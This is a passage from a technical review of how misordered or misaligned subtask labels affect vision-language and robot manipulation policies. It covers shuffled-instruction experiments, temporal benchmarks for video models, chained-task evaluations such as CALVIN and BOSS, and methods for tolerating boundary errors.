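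### Training on scrambled instructions

In *Does VLN Pretraining Work with Nonsensical or Irrelevant Instructions?*, Zhu, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained agents on instructions whose sentences were in the wrong order. They used Room-to-Room, a benchmark in which an agent follows written directions through simulated buildings. They shuffled the sentences within each instruction and did not allow the original order. The shuffling changed over 85% of the training data. For example, in "Go straight behind the blue couch. Turn left when in front of brick wall", they moved the turn first.

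They shuffled the data in pretraining, fine-tuning, or both. The table gives success rates for two agents on unaltered instructions in buildings that were new to them.

| Sentences shuffled in | HAMT | VLN-BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 57.8% | 54.7% |
| Pretraining only | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Fine-tuning only | 54.6% | 52.1% |
| Both stages | 55.7% | 53.3% |

Even with both stages shuffled, the agents lost only about two percentage points. If they could have carried out the steps in any order, a policy trained mostly on reversed instructions should also have reversed most of the test instructions. The loss was probably small because the building fixes the order. The agent can turn at the brick wall only when it gets there, wherever that sentence comes in the instruction. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that such agents rely mainly on the names of objects.

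Agents with similar success rates can still behave somewhat differently. The HAMT agent pretrained on shuffled sentences had the same outcome as the original agent, success or failure, on 79% of instructions, compared with 85% to 88% for agents that differed only in their random seed.

The results are good evidence that scrambled descriptions do little harm when the environment determines the order. They provide little evidence about cases like the apple and the orange, where the steps can be done in any order, and no one seems to have published a comparable experiment on such a task.

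### Do video models read the order?

Models now write or check many descriptions, so the rate of order errors depends partly on whether they can tell which event came first. Early video-language models could not. For *Test of Time* (2023), Bagad, Tapaswi and Snoek made 180 synthetic videos with captions such as "a red circle appears before a yellow circle". Each model had to choose between the true caption and one with the events swapped. All seven models scored between 46% and 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Six scored at least 87% when the video showed a single event, so they could recognise the shapes.

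Bagad and colleagues then trained one of the models on pairs of real clips, using swapped captions and swapped clips as wrong answers. Its accuracy rose from 49.6% to 85.7% on one dataset, where the two clips were about 59 seconds apart, but only from 48.1% to 66.5% on another, where they were about six seconds apart. Events close together are harder to put in order because the objects and scene change less between them. The subtasks in a robot recording are usually seconds apart and share one scene.

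The training seems to have taught the models more than word positions, because they also handled "First..., then..." when trained only on "before" and "after". But the ability did not always carry over to new videos. The version that reached 85.7% on real clips scored 52.5% on the synthetic shapes.

Fujiwara, Tanaka and Yu (2024), in *Chronologically Accurate Retrieval for Temporal Grounding of Motion-Language Models*, found a similar weakness in models that match text to recorded body movements. On 2,677 movements with several events, the models ranked the true description above one with the events shuffled only 63% to 67% of the time. Training with shuffled descriptions as wrong answers raised this to about 99%. Some of that gain came from style, because the true descriptions were original captions and the shuffled ones were lists of events extracted by a language model. When both had the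 same form, accuracy was 91% to 93%. Even then, a model could reject some shuffled descriptions without using the movement, because their order was implausible.

Models can also rely on the usual order of events instead of the order a video shows. In *What Happens When*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked three commercial models to put the events of instructional videos in order, then rearranged the videos and asked again. GPT-4o's accuracy on one dataset fell from 40.8% to 2.1%. In 80% of the cases where it was right about the original and wrong about the rearranged version, it gave the same answer to both. Across the three models and two datasets, this share ranged from 78% to 93%.

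In videos made by joining four unrelated clips, GPT-4o put the events in the right order 80% of the time, compared with 85% for people. This task was easier in other ways, because the clips showed easily recognised actions with abrupt cuts between them. Still, the contrast with its errors on other videos suggests that the model followed the typical sequence of events when there was one. A model like this would be most likely to mislabel the rarer order in a robot dataset, where the policy also has the fewest correct examples.

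Several other tests found that models made poor use of order. In *Burn After Reading*, Song, Du and colleagues (2025) tested 38 models on image sequences and found that they did substantially worse than people. *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that models often described a video and its reversal in the same words, for example using "ignite" for both. It also found that many benchmark questions have the same answer when the frames are shuffled, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model uses the order of the frames.

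Studies of the models' internals suggest that the models encode some order information but don't use it. In *Before It Fades* (Shin, Ro and colleagues, 2026), reversing the frames changed the models' middle layers most, and the difference shrank towards the output. Adding the difference back into later layers improved temporal reasoning in three models without retraining. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) found that one model family, Molmo2, relied on the position numbers attached to frames. Correcting those numbers on a reversed video was enough to make it report the forward events.

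### Newer models and missing frames

The best recent models do much better. *EvOrderBench* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed models four or six frames from a video of someone handling objects and asked which of two actions came first. Some sets of frames did not show the order. In one, a lamp is off and a notebook is closed at the start, and both have changed by the next frame. For these sets the correct answer was "unclear", and the instructions told the models to say so.

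| Model | Correct when the frames settle the order | Answers "unclear" when they don't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97.7% | 96.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.8% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | 95.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, without reasoning | 77.0% | 69.5% |
| MiniCPM-V4.7 | 93.9% | 21.6% |

MiniCPM-V4.7 would look nearly as good as the leading models on a test where every question had an answer. If a labelling system sampled too few frames to show the order of two actions, the model would still confidently give one. The models' unsupported answers matched the true order more often than chance, but they were biased toward putting the visible action first. When the frames showed only one of the two actions, that action had come first in 52.6% of cases, but the models that gave an order put it first in 52% to 88%. A brief action that falls between frames is therefore likely to be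 placed too late in the description.

Models can also make order errors when they check an existing description. *Caved or Convinced* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that five of nine video models could identify the order of two events, but four of those five still accepted a false claim about it. When the sampled frames missed the events, all nine accepted true and false claims at the same rate. The proposed remedy ignores the claim and compares the model's scores for the frames played forwards and backwards. This raised order accuracy to between 0.92 and 1.00 for the models that could identify the order, and the method gave no answer for those that could not. A labelling system could similarly ask a model for the order of events before showing it the description.

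### Copying a description to another recording

A true description can become false when software copies it to a second recording. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a robot picks up an apple and an orange in one recording and picks them up in the opposite order in another. If each recording has a single label, the copied description is wrong only about the order, which is harmless if the user doesn't care about it. The error is more serious when the recordings are cut into subtasks with their own labels, because "pick up the apple" is then attached to the robot picking up the orange, and vice versa. A policy trained on enough of these labels will fetch the wrong fruit even when the user asks for only one.

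The shorter windows also make the error easier to find, because a checker only has to see which fruit is in the gripper. Wei and colleagues first have Qwen3.8-27B compare the annotations with the images and task instruction. GPT-5.6 Sol then reviews and corrects them, and people make the final check. The human check seems worthwhile because Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy varied so much in Feng and colleagues' test, although judging the order of two actions from a few frames is harder than naming a fruit.

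### Turning order words into logic

Another way to handle "before" and "after" is to translate them into a formula that has only one reading. Linear temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models* (2024) uses it in LIMP, a system that translates a person's instruction into a formula and plans movements to satisfy it. Write $p$ for putting the block in the drawer and $c$ for closing the drawer. With $\neg$ for "not", $\mathcal{U}$ for "until" and $\mathcal{F}$ for "eventually", the correct order is

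$$(\neg c \;\mathcal{U}\; p) \wedge \mathcal{F} c.$$

"Put the block in before closing the drawer" and "close the drawer after putting the block in" become the same formula, which requires the robot to close the drawer eventually, but not until it has put the block in. The wording therefore no longer affects the plan.

LIMP's evaluation measures temporal alignment, the share of instructions for which the plan's sequence of subgoals matches what the person meant. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) reports the results for 150 instructions. It compares LIMP with NLMap-SayCan, which has a language model list the steps, and Code-as-Policies, which has a language model write a program. The table shows four of the five groups.

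| Type of instruction | Number | LIMP | NLMap-SayCan | Code-as-Policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple phrasing | 25 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Complex or indirect language | 25 | 80% | 96% | 68% |
| Complex temporal structure | 37 | 76% | 32% | 35% |
| Temporal structure with spatial constraints | 39 | 92% | 41% | 38% |

LIMP's advantage is large where timing is complicated, but not all of it comes from understanding order. The comparison systems had particular trouble with prohibitions, such as an instruction in the third group to visit an elevator, a front desk and a kitchen table, and never to return to the elevator after seeing the desk. All three systems used a version of GPT-4 from 2023, so a current model might need less help from the logic. A well-ordered plan did not always succeed, since LIMP's plans met every constraint for only 65% and 79% of the instructions in the last two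 groups.

The logic guarantees only that a plan satisfies the formula. If a hindsight description has the events in the wrong order, a faithful translation will too. But a formula can be tested against the recording. If the block went in before the drawer closed, the test would accept "before closing the drawer, it put the block in" and reject "it closed the drawer, then put the block in". The test needs a reliable record of which actions happened and when, and even the best general model Wei and colleagues tested on their benchmark had a skill F1 of only 21.4.

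## How the errors add up when subtasks are chained

Clearing the desk in the example recording takes four steps, and a robot that fails at one of them usually can't complete the rest. A modest error rate on single instructions can therefore become a high one on the whole task. Suppose a task has $k$ subtasks, each of which succeeds with probability $s$ from a suitable starting state. Between them are $k-1$ handovers. A handover succeeds, with probability $t$, if the agent stops at the right time and leaves a state from which the next subtask can start. If all these events are independent, the chance of completing the chain is

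$$P = s^k\, t^{\,k-1}.$$

For $s = t = 0.95$ and $k = 5$, this is $0.95^9$, or about 0.63. The table gives the result for other lengths and handover rates, with $s$ fixed at 0.95. The longest chain has 23 steps, which is the average number of segments in the long recordings in Wei and colleagues' benchmark.

| Subtasks | Perfect handovers | $t = 0.95$ | $t = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 70% | 42% |
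| 5 | 77% | 63% | 32% |
| 10 | 60% | 38% | 8% |
| 23 | 31% | 10% | 0.2% |

Label errors can lower either probability. A label that pairs "pick up the block" with the wrong movements lowers $s$, and a boundary that causes a completion head to learn to stop too soon lowers $t$. The score on a chain depends only on their product, so a low score doesn't show whether $s$ or $t$ is responsible.

### Two ways the formula can be wrong

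Errors often share causes, which makes the formula too pessimistic. Suppose a robot completes every step in half of its scenes but only 60% of steps in the other half, where glare affects the camera. Its average is 80%, so with perfect handovers the formula predicts success on 33% of five-step chains. But the robot completes all the chains in the good scenes and 8% of those in the bad ones, or 54% overall. A clock fault that shifted one laboratory's labels might have the same effect if it mainly hurt the policy in scenes resembling that laboratory.

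The formula can also be too optimistic, because one subtask's end state changes the chances of the next. Call the state in which a subtask actually leaves the robot and the scene a chained state. Let $p_i(x)$ be the chance of completing subtask $i$ from state $x$, let $d_i$ be the distribution of clean starting states in a test of that subtask alone, and let $q_i$ be the distribution of chained states after the earlier subtasks have succeeded. Then

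$$s_i = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim d_i}[p_i(x)], \qquad c_i = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q_i}[p_i(x)], \qquad t_i = \frac{c_i}{s_i}.$$

If the evaluator decides when to move on, the chance of completing the chain is exactly $s_1 \prod_{i \ge 2} s_i t_i$. The simple formula also assumes that all the $s_i$ are equal and all the $t_i$ are equal. When the evaluator decides, a handover rate below 1 means that the policy does worse from chained states than from clean ones.

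Label noise and unfamiliar starting states are different problems. Label noise lowers $p_i(x)$ even when $x$ is a familiar state. A starting state $x$ reached by chaining is unfamiliar if the training windows for that instruction never covered it, even if their labels are accurate. But the two problems are connected, because the window boundaries determine which starting states the policy is trained on for each instruction.

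Suppose the boundary after "pick up the block" is always at second 6 of the desk recording, when the gripper closes, instead of second 7. The policy is then trained on "put the block in the drawer" only from states in which the block still has to be lifted. As with labels that are one second late, the error goes unnoticed when the instructions follow the recorded order. It appears when the user follows "pick up the block" with an instruction from other recordings, such as "put the block on the shelf", whose windows all start with the block in the air.

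Inconsistent boundaries could even help the policy move from one subtask to the next. If the boundary varies between seconds 6 and 7.5, the policy practises putting the block away from a range of starting states, although it also learns a vaguer meaning for each instruction. This may be one reason why the random windows of LangLfP did no obvious harm in chained tests. A study of chained tasks therefore can't simply treat poor boundaries as noise that lowers every probability of success.

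### CALVIN's five-instruction test

Mees and colleagues built a test of chained instructions into CALVIN. The test has 1,000 different chains of five instructions, such as opening the drawer, pushing a block into it, taking an object out, stacking the blocks and closing the drawer. They excluded chains that were impossible from the starting scene, that went back and forth between the same states, or that repeated similar tasks. The robot returns to a neutral position before each chain but not between its steps.

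The simulator applies the same task definitions that were used to label the training windows to check when a step is complete, and only then gives the next instruction. As in Lynch and Sermanet's four-stage test, the policy doesn't have to detect when it has finished a step. The test still covers one part of the handover, because the policy starts each step from whatever state the previous step left.

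The next table shows results for the best-performing version of the 2022 baseline, trained and tested in the same environment. The third column gives the success rates expected from the first step's rate if all steps were independent and equally hard. The last column gives each measured rate divided by the one above it.

| Instructions completed in a row | Measured | Predicted from the first step | Success on this step after completing the earlier ones |
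|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.9% | 48.9% | 48.9% |
| 2 | 12.9% | 23.9% | 26% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 11.7% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 5.7% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.08% | 2.8% | 16% |

The independence assumption fails badly here. The policy completed all five instructions about 35 times less often than the first step's success rate would predict. The last two rows rest on very few successes, but the largest drop came at the second step, which has plenty of data and a success rate 54% of the first step's.

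Harder instructions later in the chain could explain some of this, since steps such as unstacking blocks can come only after others. But Mees and colleagues also found that performance depended heavily on the robot's initial position. This policy succeeded in 53.9% of attempts when each task started from the first frame of a demonstration, and in 48.9% of first steps from the neutral position. For a version with a touch sensor, the figures were 54.2% and 28.5%. The two tests use different mixes of tasks, so not all of that gap is due to the starting position. But each comparison uses one trained policy with one set of labels, so label errors don't explain the difference unless they matter more from some starting positions than others.

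The effect doesn't always run in this direction, since LangLfP did slightly better on chains than independence predicted.

Later policies complete many more instructions in a row. The usual measure is the average number completed out of five, which is 0.65 for the baseline above. *DreamFormer* (Kotb, Weber and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.52 for its own system in the single-environment test, against 2.34 for LUMOS, an earlier system of the same type. If every step had the same chance of success, 2.52 would correspond to about 78% per step and 29% of chains completed. In an environment not seen in training, its system averaged 1.30, against 0.67 for HULC. These aren't the benchmark's leading scores, which the paper credits to systems that start from large pretrained models.

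*DreamFormer* trains its policy inside a learned simulation of the environment, so training includes states caused by the policy's own mistakes. Behaviour cloning uses only states that the demonstrator reached. Training on the policy's mistakes could help when each subtask starts from the state the previous one left. However, the comparison with HULC changes the whole training method, so it does not show how much of the gain comes from including those mistakes.

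### A potato in the bowl

A step that succeeds can still disrupt a later one. *BOSS* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that puts a potato in a bowl and then has to move the bowl to a cabinet. The potato does not physically prevent this, but every training example of moving the bowl showed an empty one. The paper calls this problem observation space shift, which occurs when a change in an irrelevant fact about the scene disrupts a skill's policy. A fact is irrelevant if it is neither a condition for starting the skill nor one of its effects.

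The benchmark has three tests, all in the LIBERO simulator:

| Test | Tasks | Change to the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Single change | 44 | One change of the kind that an earlier skill would make |
| Accumulated changes | 88 | Two or three such changes |
| Real chain | 10 | The robot performs three skills in a row |

On the first and simplest test, average performance fell by 67%, 35% and 34% for three behaviour-cloning methods and by 54% for OpenVLA, an open-source vision-language-action model. This is good evidence that starting states matter on their own, because the policy, its training labels and the requested skill stayed the same. The arm also did not have to perform the earlier skill, so accumulated position errors can't explain the drop.

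Resetting the scene between steps would undo the earlier work. For example, taking the potato out of the bowl would make the second skill easier but prevent the task from being completed. Yang, Zhao and colleagues instead tried generating more training data with objects moved, added or placed inside others. A program can produce up to 1,727 variants of the 44 tasks by making one change to each, and many more by making several. They found that training on a larger, more varied set was not enough to solve the problem.

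A finer set of labels wouldn't obviously help either. "Move the bowl to the cabinet" already describes accurately what the robot should do, whether or not there is a potato in the bowl. The training data lack recordings of the robot following that instruction with something in the bowl.

### Clean starts and chained starts in household tasks

Rui, Zuo and colleagues compared clean and chained starts directly in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (July 2026). They used BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated benchmark of household activities, and trained versions of π0.5 on demonstrations cut into skills such as moving to an object, picking it up and opening a door. For the clean starts, they restored the simulator to the first frame of a demonstration segment held out of training. A vision-language model judged success, and people reviewed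 its decisions.

| Skill | Successes from a clean start |
|---|---|
| Move to an object | 27 of 35 |
| Pick up | 28 of 29 |
| Place in a container | 11 of 13 |
| Place on a surface | 6 of 6 |
| Open a door | 7 of 7 |
| Close a door | 4 of 6 |
| Turn on a switch | 7 of 8 |

The paper's headline range of 77–100% covers only selected skills and excludes closing a door, which was at 67%. Several samples are too small for the exact rates to be reliable.

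In the chained test, an agent called the same skills one after another in ten tasks, with three versions of each. Every 200 simulator steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged from the camera images whether the current skill was complete. If it wasn't, the agent could continue, retry or change its plan. The tasks had reference sequences of 4 to 26 skills, and the robot completed 19.5% of the reference steps on average. It did best at turning on a radio, completing 50.0% of the four reference steps, and worst at hiding Easter eggs, completing none of the 12.

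In the clean-start tests, the agent succeeded in 90 of 104 attempts, or 87%. If ordinary failures simply added up, with every step having that success rate and a run ending at its first failure, average progress on tasks of these lengths would be about 45%. The actual average of 19.5% would require a success rate of about 68% per step, which implies a handover rate of roughly 0.79. This estimate is rough because the mix of skills differs between the two tests. The agent could also retry, so the success rate of a single attempt was probably lower still.

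The chained runs differed in scoring as well as in starting states. One person scored them from video against a single reference plan, so a robot that found another valid way to do the task could lose credit. Rui and colleagues also could not reset the robot to a clean state partway through a chain. Such a reset would have shown whether the later steps failed because of the state they started in or because they were harder.

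A high score from clean starts also does not rule out badly placed boundaries as a cause of the chained failures, because the clean starting states come from the same subtask annotations as the training windows. If the annotators started every "pick up" segment only when the hand was already beside the object, neither the training data nor the clean-start test would include a longer reach. The policy would pass that test but fail in a chain whenever the previous skill stopped too far from the object.

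### Close enough to see or close enough to reach

Rui and colleagues examined one handover between subtasks by changing the definition of "arrived" in the agent's checks. In the first version, a move to an object was complete when the robot reached the right area. In the second, the object had to be within arm's reach. They ran each of the ten tasks once under each rule, with the same policies and starting scenes.

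| | Right area | Within arm's reach |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at moving to an object | 74 | 99 |
| Failures from not being ready for the next skill | 23 | 35 |
| Failures from looking for or choosing the object | 31 | 37 |
| Failures in carrying out the movement | 61 | 58 |
| Tasks completed | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The stricter rule made the robot try again when it stopped too far away. It then succeeded with the radio, but one extra success in ten runs could easily be chance. More readiness failures don't mean the robot got worse, because the new rule counted stops as failures that the old one would have accepted.

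Most of the remaining failures came after the robot had reached the object. Under the stricter rule, 31 of the 58 movement failures were grasps that did not close or hold, 15 involved handles, switches or buttons that did not respond, and 12 involved misplaced objects. These categories come from the model's stated reasons, which people didn't check. They reviewed a sample of 21 of its decisions that a skill had failed, and agreed with 20.

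People who label training data face the same choice. If the segment labeled "move to the radio" ends when the radio comes into view, the policy learns to stop there and has to start the next instruction from a distance.

### Training a policy for the moment it takes over

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation*, changed the policy instead of the agent's checks. Their paper, from November 2026, concerns robots in which a general-purpose model plans the task and calls a learned policy for physical contact. By the policy's "handoff boundary" they mean a region of starting states, not a time in a recording. For a command $u$ and a tolerated failure rate $\epsilon$, it is

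$$\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(\pi, u) = \{\, o : P_\pi(o, u) \ge 1 - \epsilon \,\},$$

where $P_\pi(o,u)$ is the chance that the policy $\pi$ completes the command when it starts from observation $o$.

A policy trained on whole demonstrations has learned to start from the beginning of a task, so it may succeed from only a small range of states partway through. Fang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned π0.5 on short segments in which the robot touches an object. For grasps, each segment starts with the gripper 8 to 12 centimetres above the grasp point, at varied horizontal positions and angles. The agent's prompt instructs it to move the gripper into this starting range before calling the policy. After each call, the agent checks the result and moves the gripper back if it needs another attempt.

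They then tested the policy alone on its 147 subtasks. It succeeded in 93.2% of attempts from training poses in clean scenes, 89.8% from training poses in randomised scenes, and 83.7% from new poses. Success was at least 82.2% when the gripper started within 40 millimetres of the training trajectories, but 59.1% when it started more than 60 millimetres away. In the full system, 91.1% of first handovers were within 40 millimetres, so the agent mostly followed the rule.

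Fang and colleagues mainly compare against Harness VLA, in which an agent calls a policy trained on whole tasks. They replaced its policy, added their handover rules, or did both. They tested on 50 tasks in randomised scenes from RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, with ten attempts at each task.

| | Original agent prompt | With the handover rules |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-task policy | 72.0% | 86.0% |
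| Policy trained on contact segments | 93.0% | 98.4% |

The 86.0% and 72.0% results use the same whole-task policy, trained on the same labels, so the 14-point gain comes from the agent's behaviour alone. Better starting states may not explain all of that gain, because the rules for choosing them also tell the agent to ask for one short step at a time, inspect the result and recover from failures. Each version of the system also explored the tasks and wrote its own notes before the test.

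The gain from changing the policy, from 72.0% to 93.0%, is harder to interpret. The old and new policies differ in base model, training data and how they represent actions, and the new one also trains on shorter segments with more varied starting poses. Any of these differences could account for part of the gain. Training the new policy on the same short segments with only one starting pose would have shown how much the variety contributed, and training it on badly cut segments would have measured the effect of boundary errors.

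Harness VLA gives an example of a policy called from unsuitable starting states. When the agent corrected the arm and called the policy again, the gripper was 80.1 millimetres from the training trajectories on average, and only 36.8% of those episodes succeeded. The low success rate exaggerates the effect of distance, because the agent made a second call only after something had already gone wrong.

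The benchmark also gave the agent a correct success signal, so the agent could not declare success by mistake. Results also varied widely by agent. With the same policy and rules, the success rate on 30 of the tasks was 98.7% with Claude Opus 5.5, 85.0% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 67.7% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The 98.4% in the table therefore reflects a strong agent and reliable feedback as well as a better-trained policy.

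In a second stage, Fang and colleagues trained the policy on successful runs of the whole system, after removing detours and failed attempts. The agent could then hand over earlier, which cut the time per attempt by 37.5% without lowering success. Because those runs start from states the system itself encounters, they provide training data for chained subtasks. But removing the failed attempts also removes examples of recovery.

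### How much is due to segmentation?

The results so far mainly concern starting states. Three other studies changed how recordings were cut up, each in a different part of the system.

In *RDD*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the segments used to train the planner and kept the low-level policy unchanged. The planner is a vision-language model that learns from a few demonstrations, cut into subtasks, which instructions to give. If the cuts don't resemble those in the policy's training data, the planner may learn to give instructions that the policy can't follow.

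RDD looks for cuts that the policy would recognise. For each possible segment $I$ of a new demonstration, it finds a similar segment $\tilde I$ in the policy's training data. It then chooses the division $P$ of the recording that maximises

$$\sum_{I \in P} |I| \cdot \left( -\,\delta(I, \tilde I) \;-\; \alpha \left| 1 - \frac{|I|}{|\tilde I|} \right| \right).$$

Here $|I|$ is the segment's duration and $\delta$ measures how different the two segments' first and last images are. The other term penalises a difference in length, with weight $\alpha$. Multiplying by the duration stops the method from favouring a segmentation just because it has a few long segments or many short ones.

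Yan and colleagues compared this with several other ways to cut the same demonstrations, three per task. The table shows average success over 13 simulated tasks and ten runs, with the reported spread.

| Segments used to train the planner | Success |
|---|---|
| No training on the new tasks | 52.6% ± 8.2 |
| Ten equal parts | 71.3% ± 5.4 |
| Cuts at visual changes (UVD) | 71.4% ± 5.1 |
| Cuts chosen by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.6% ± 4.7 |
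| RDD | 74.9% ± 6.9 |
| Task-specific rule also used for the policy's data | 75.1% ± 4.7 |

Cutting every demonstration into ten equal parts was only 3.8 percentage points worse than using the policy's own rule. Training the planner at all made about five times as much difference. The differences between segmentation methods are also small compared with the variation between runs. In another test with three runs, RDD averaged 81.1%, about six points higher than in this test, although UVD again scored lower than RDD, at 75.6%.

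Boundaries may matter more than this result suggests, because the policy had learned from consistently cut segments and never trained on the equal parts. A planner with poor cuts might choose an awkward instruction or switch at the wrong time, but the policy could still interpret familiar instructions. Yan and colleagues also left out tasks with a success rate of 35% or less under the best planner, so the policy already did reasonably well on those that remained.

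### Finer labels for the policy

*Atomic Action Slicing* (Tabakov, Kiyamousavi and colleagues, 2025) changed the policy's training data. It divided 825 LIBERO demonstrations into 2,124 segments, each with an action such as grasping a bowl or placing it in a drawer. A planner supplied the list of steps, and a vision-language model then chose the boundaries. Software accepted the result only if it had the right number of steps in the right order and each step had a plausible length. These checks can catch a missing step but not a boundary that is half a second late.

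After fine-tuning on the segments, an existing policy called CLIP-RT+ improved from 83.8% to 88.8% on LIBERO-Long and from 94.2% to 95.3% on LIBERO-Goal. The larger gain on long tasks is partly what we would expect if errors compound. LIBERO-Long had about 3.5 segments per demonstration, so if steps were independent, raising per-step success from about 95.1% to 96.7% would be enough to produce the gain.

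But the new policy had additional training, and Tabakov and colleagues report no version that received the same amount of training on the uncut demonstrations. The improvement could therefore come from finer labels, more training or both. They also report no version with deliberately misplaced cuts, so the results don't show how accurate the boundaries need to be.

For a fairer training comparison, Wei and colleagues ran control tests on two versions of π0.5 with the same training budget. One was trained on descriptions of the whole task, and the other with added labels for each short action. At test time, though, the second version also had a Qwen3.8-27B planner, which used a stored plan for the task to choose each short instruction.

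| Test | Whole-task labels | Short-action labels and planner |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 95.0% | 98.2% |
| LIBERO-Plus, spatial tasks | 93.0% | 92.5% |
| LIBERO-Plus, object tasks | 85.2% | 91.9% |
| LIBERO-Plus, goal tasks | 79.9% | 86.3% |
| LIBERO-Plus, long tasks | 78.6% | 82.3% |
| RoboTwin, clean scenes | 80.7% | 82.0% |
| RoboTwin, randomised scenes | 48.0% | 50.3% |

LIBERO-Plus changes the scenes and other conditions to test robustness. Its long tasks gained 3.7 points, less than the 6.6 points on object tasks and 6.4 on goal tasks. We'd expect the long tasks to gain the most if the labels helped mainly by improving handovers. The planner may have helped by giving the policy a clearer description of which object or goal to pursue, or the finer labels may have taught the policy to use such descriptions.

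The table is not enough to tell these explanations apart because the labels and the planner always appear together. A planner may not help by itself, since giving policies one subtask at a time often lowered success in *SEES* until they had further training. Comparing accurate and inaccurate short-action labels with the same planner would have tested the effect of the boundaries directly.

### What no study isolates

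The next table summarises what changed in each comparison.

| Comparison | Policy's training labels | Starting states | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Zhao and colleagues, one change to the scene | Same | Different | Nothing by design |
| Rui and colleagues, clean against chained | Same | Different | Scoring, retries and the mix of skills |
| Fang and colleagues, handover rules added | Same | Different | Commands, checks and the agent's notes |
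| Yan and colleagues, different cuts | Same | Not controlled | The planner's training segments |
| Tabakov and colleagues, before and after | Different | Not deliberately changed | Amount of training |
| Wei and colleagues, short against whole-task labels | Different | Not deliberately changed | A planner with stored plans |

The evidence that unfamiliar starting states hurt performance is stronger than the evidence on segmentation, because *BOSS* changed the starting states while keeping the policy and its labels fixed, and performance fell by at least a third. The gains from different segmentation are mostly between one and seven points. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because *BOSS* deliberately made the starting states harder, while neither study that changed the policy's labels deliberately made the labels worse.

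No study in the table trains the same policy on the same recordings, once with accurate boundaries and once with misplaced ones, and then tests both versions from clean and chained states. If the misplaced boundaries lowered performance from both kinds of start, that would point to label noise. If they lowered it only from chained states, that would suggest they had removed useful starting states from the training data, a problem that clean-start tests are likely to miss.

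## Training methods that tolerate or repair misaligned labels

A training method can compensate for a wrong label only if something else about the label is right. For example, a boundary may be close to the correct time, the right description may be a few seconds away, or the order of events may be correct even though the times are useless. The table groups methods by what they assume is correct, because that determines which errors they can't handle.

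| Approach | What must still be correct | Errors it can absorb | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft boundaries | The time, to within the width of the blur | Small random shifts | Constant or large offsets |
| Multiple-instance losses | The right description is somewhere nearby | Offsets of several seconds, steps described out of order | Events nobody described, steps that always occur together |
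| Sequence alignment | The list of events and their order | Wrong or missing times | Reversed, missing or extra events |
| Boundary repair | A few reference recordings or a physical signal | Constant and random shifts | Bad references, recordings with different steps |
| Masking | Knowledge of which labels are wrong | Any error that somebody has found | Errors nobody has found |

### Blurring the boundary

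RACE, the method introduced in *When to Switch*, treats boundaries as approximate. Its VLA plans a series of actions at once, 20 in the tests below, and learns to predict where in the series the phase of movement changes. The labels don't come from descriptions. An algorithm called PELT cuts each demonstration where the statistics of the arm's movements change, and RACE then spreads each cut over the neighbouring steps. A step $d$ steps from the nearest cut gets the target

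$$p = e^{-d^2/2},$$

which is 1 at the cut, 0.61 one step away, 0.14 two steps away and 0.01 three steps away. Beyond that the target is zero. At ten steps a second, the blur reaches 0.3 seconds in each direction.

On VLABench, a simulated manipulation benchmark, these soft labels gave a success rate of 33.0%, against 32.3% for hard labels that mark only the cut itself. The gap is about 18 of the 2,500 test episodes, which is too small to show that soft labels work better, since the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 percentage points. Three training runs with soft labels ranged from 32.9% to 33.8%, a wider spread than the gap, and the hard-label figure seems to come from a single run.

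The source of the labels made a larger difference. In the next table, precision is the share of labels within three steps of a real phase change, as recorded by the program that generated the demonstrations. Recall is the share of real phase changes that have a label within three steps.

| Source of the transition times | Precision | Recall | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transition labels | – | – | 28.1% |
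| Random times | 0.30 | 0.28 | 28.5% |
| Moments when the arm moves slowest | 0.40 | 0.21 | 31.2% |
| PELT | 0.82 | 0.70 | 33.0% |

Random timing labels did little harm because the network learned to ignore them, which is possible when the label is only an extra hint. But a policy that learned to ignore mistimed descriptions would stop following instructions.

The slowest moments matched the real changes little better than random times did, yet they scored 2.7 points higher. Perhaps consistency matters as well as accuracy, since the arm tends to slow down at similar points and a network can learn to predict them.

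RACE's blur is narrow compared with annotators' errors. At the average agreement that Moltisanti and colleagues measured, two annotators would differ by about 0.7 seconds on a three-second action. A wider blur, like the gradual stop targets in *SEES*, covers more of these errors but leaves less of a short action clearly labelled. No symmetric blur corrects a constant offset, because the blur is still centred on the wrong time.

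Giving actions near a boundary less weight in the cloning loss also has a limit. If late windows provide the only examples of a state under their description, the next action is still the only training target there, however small its weight. The lower weight helps only to the extent that a real network generalises from other states.

### Choosing among nearby descriptions

Narrated videos have alignment errors too large to handle with a reasonable amount of label blurring. *End-to-End Learning of Visual Representations from Uncurated Instructional Videos* (Miech, Laptev and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that about half of the clip and narration pairs in HowTo100M are misaligned. The paper addresses this with a loss called MIL-NCE, which combines multiple-instance learning and noise-contrastive estimation. Multiple-instance learning assumes that at least one member of a group is a correct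 example, without knowing which. Noise-contrastive estimation trains a model to tell real pairs from mismatched ones.

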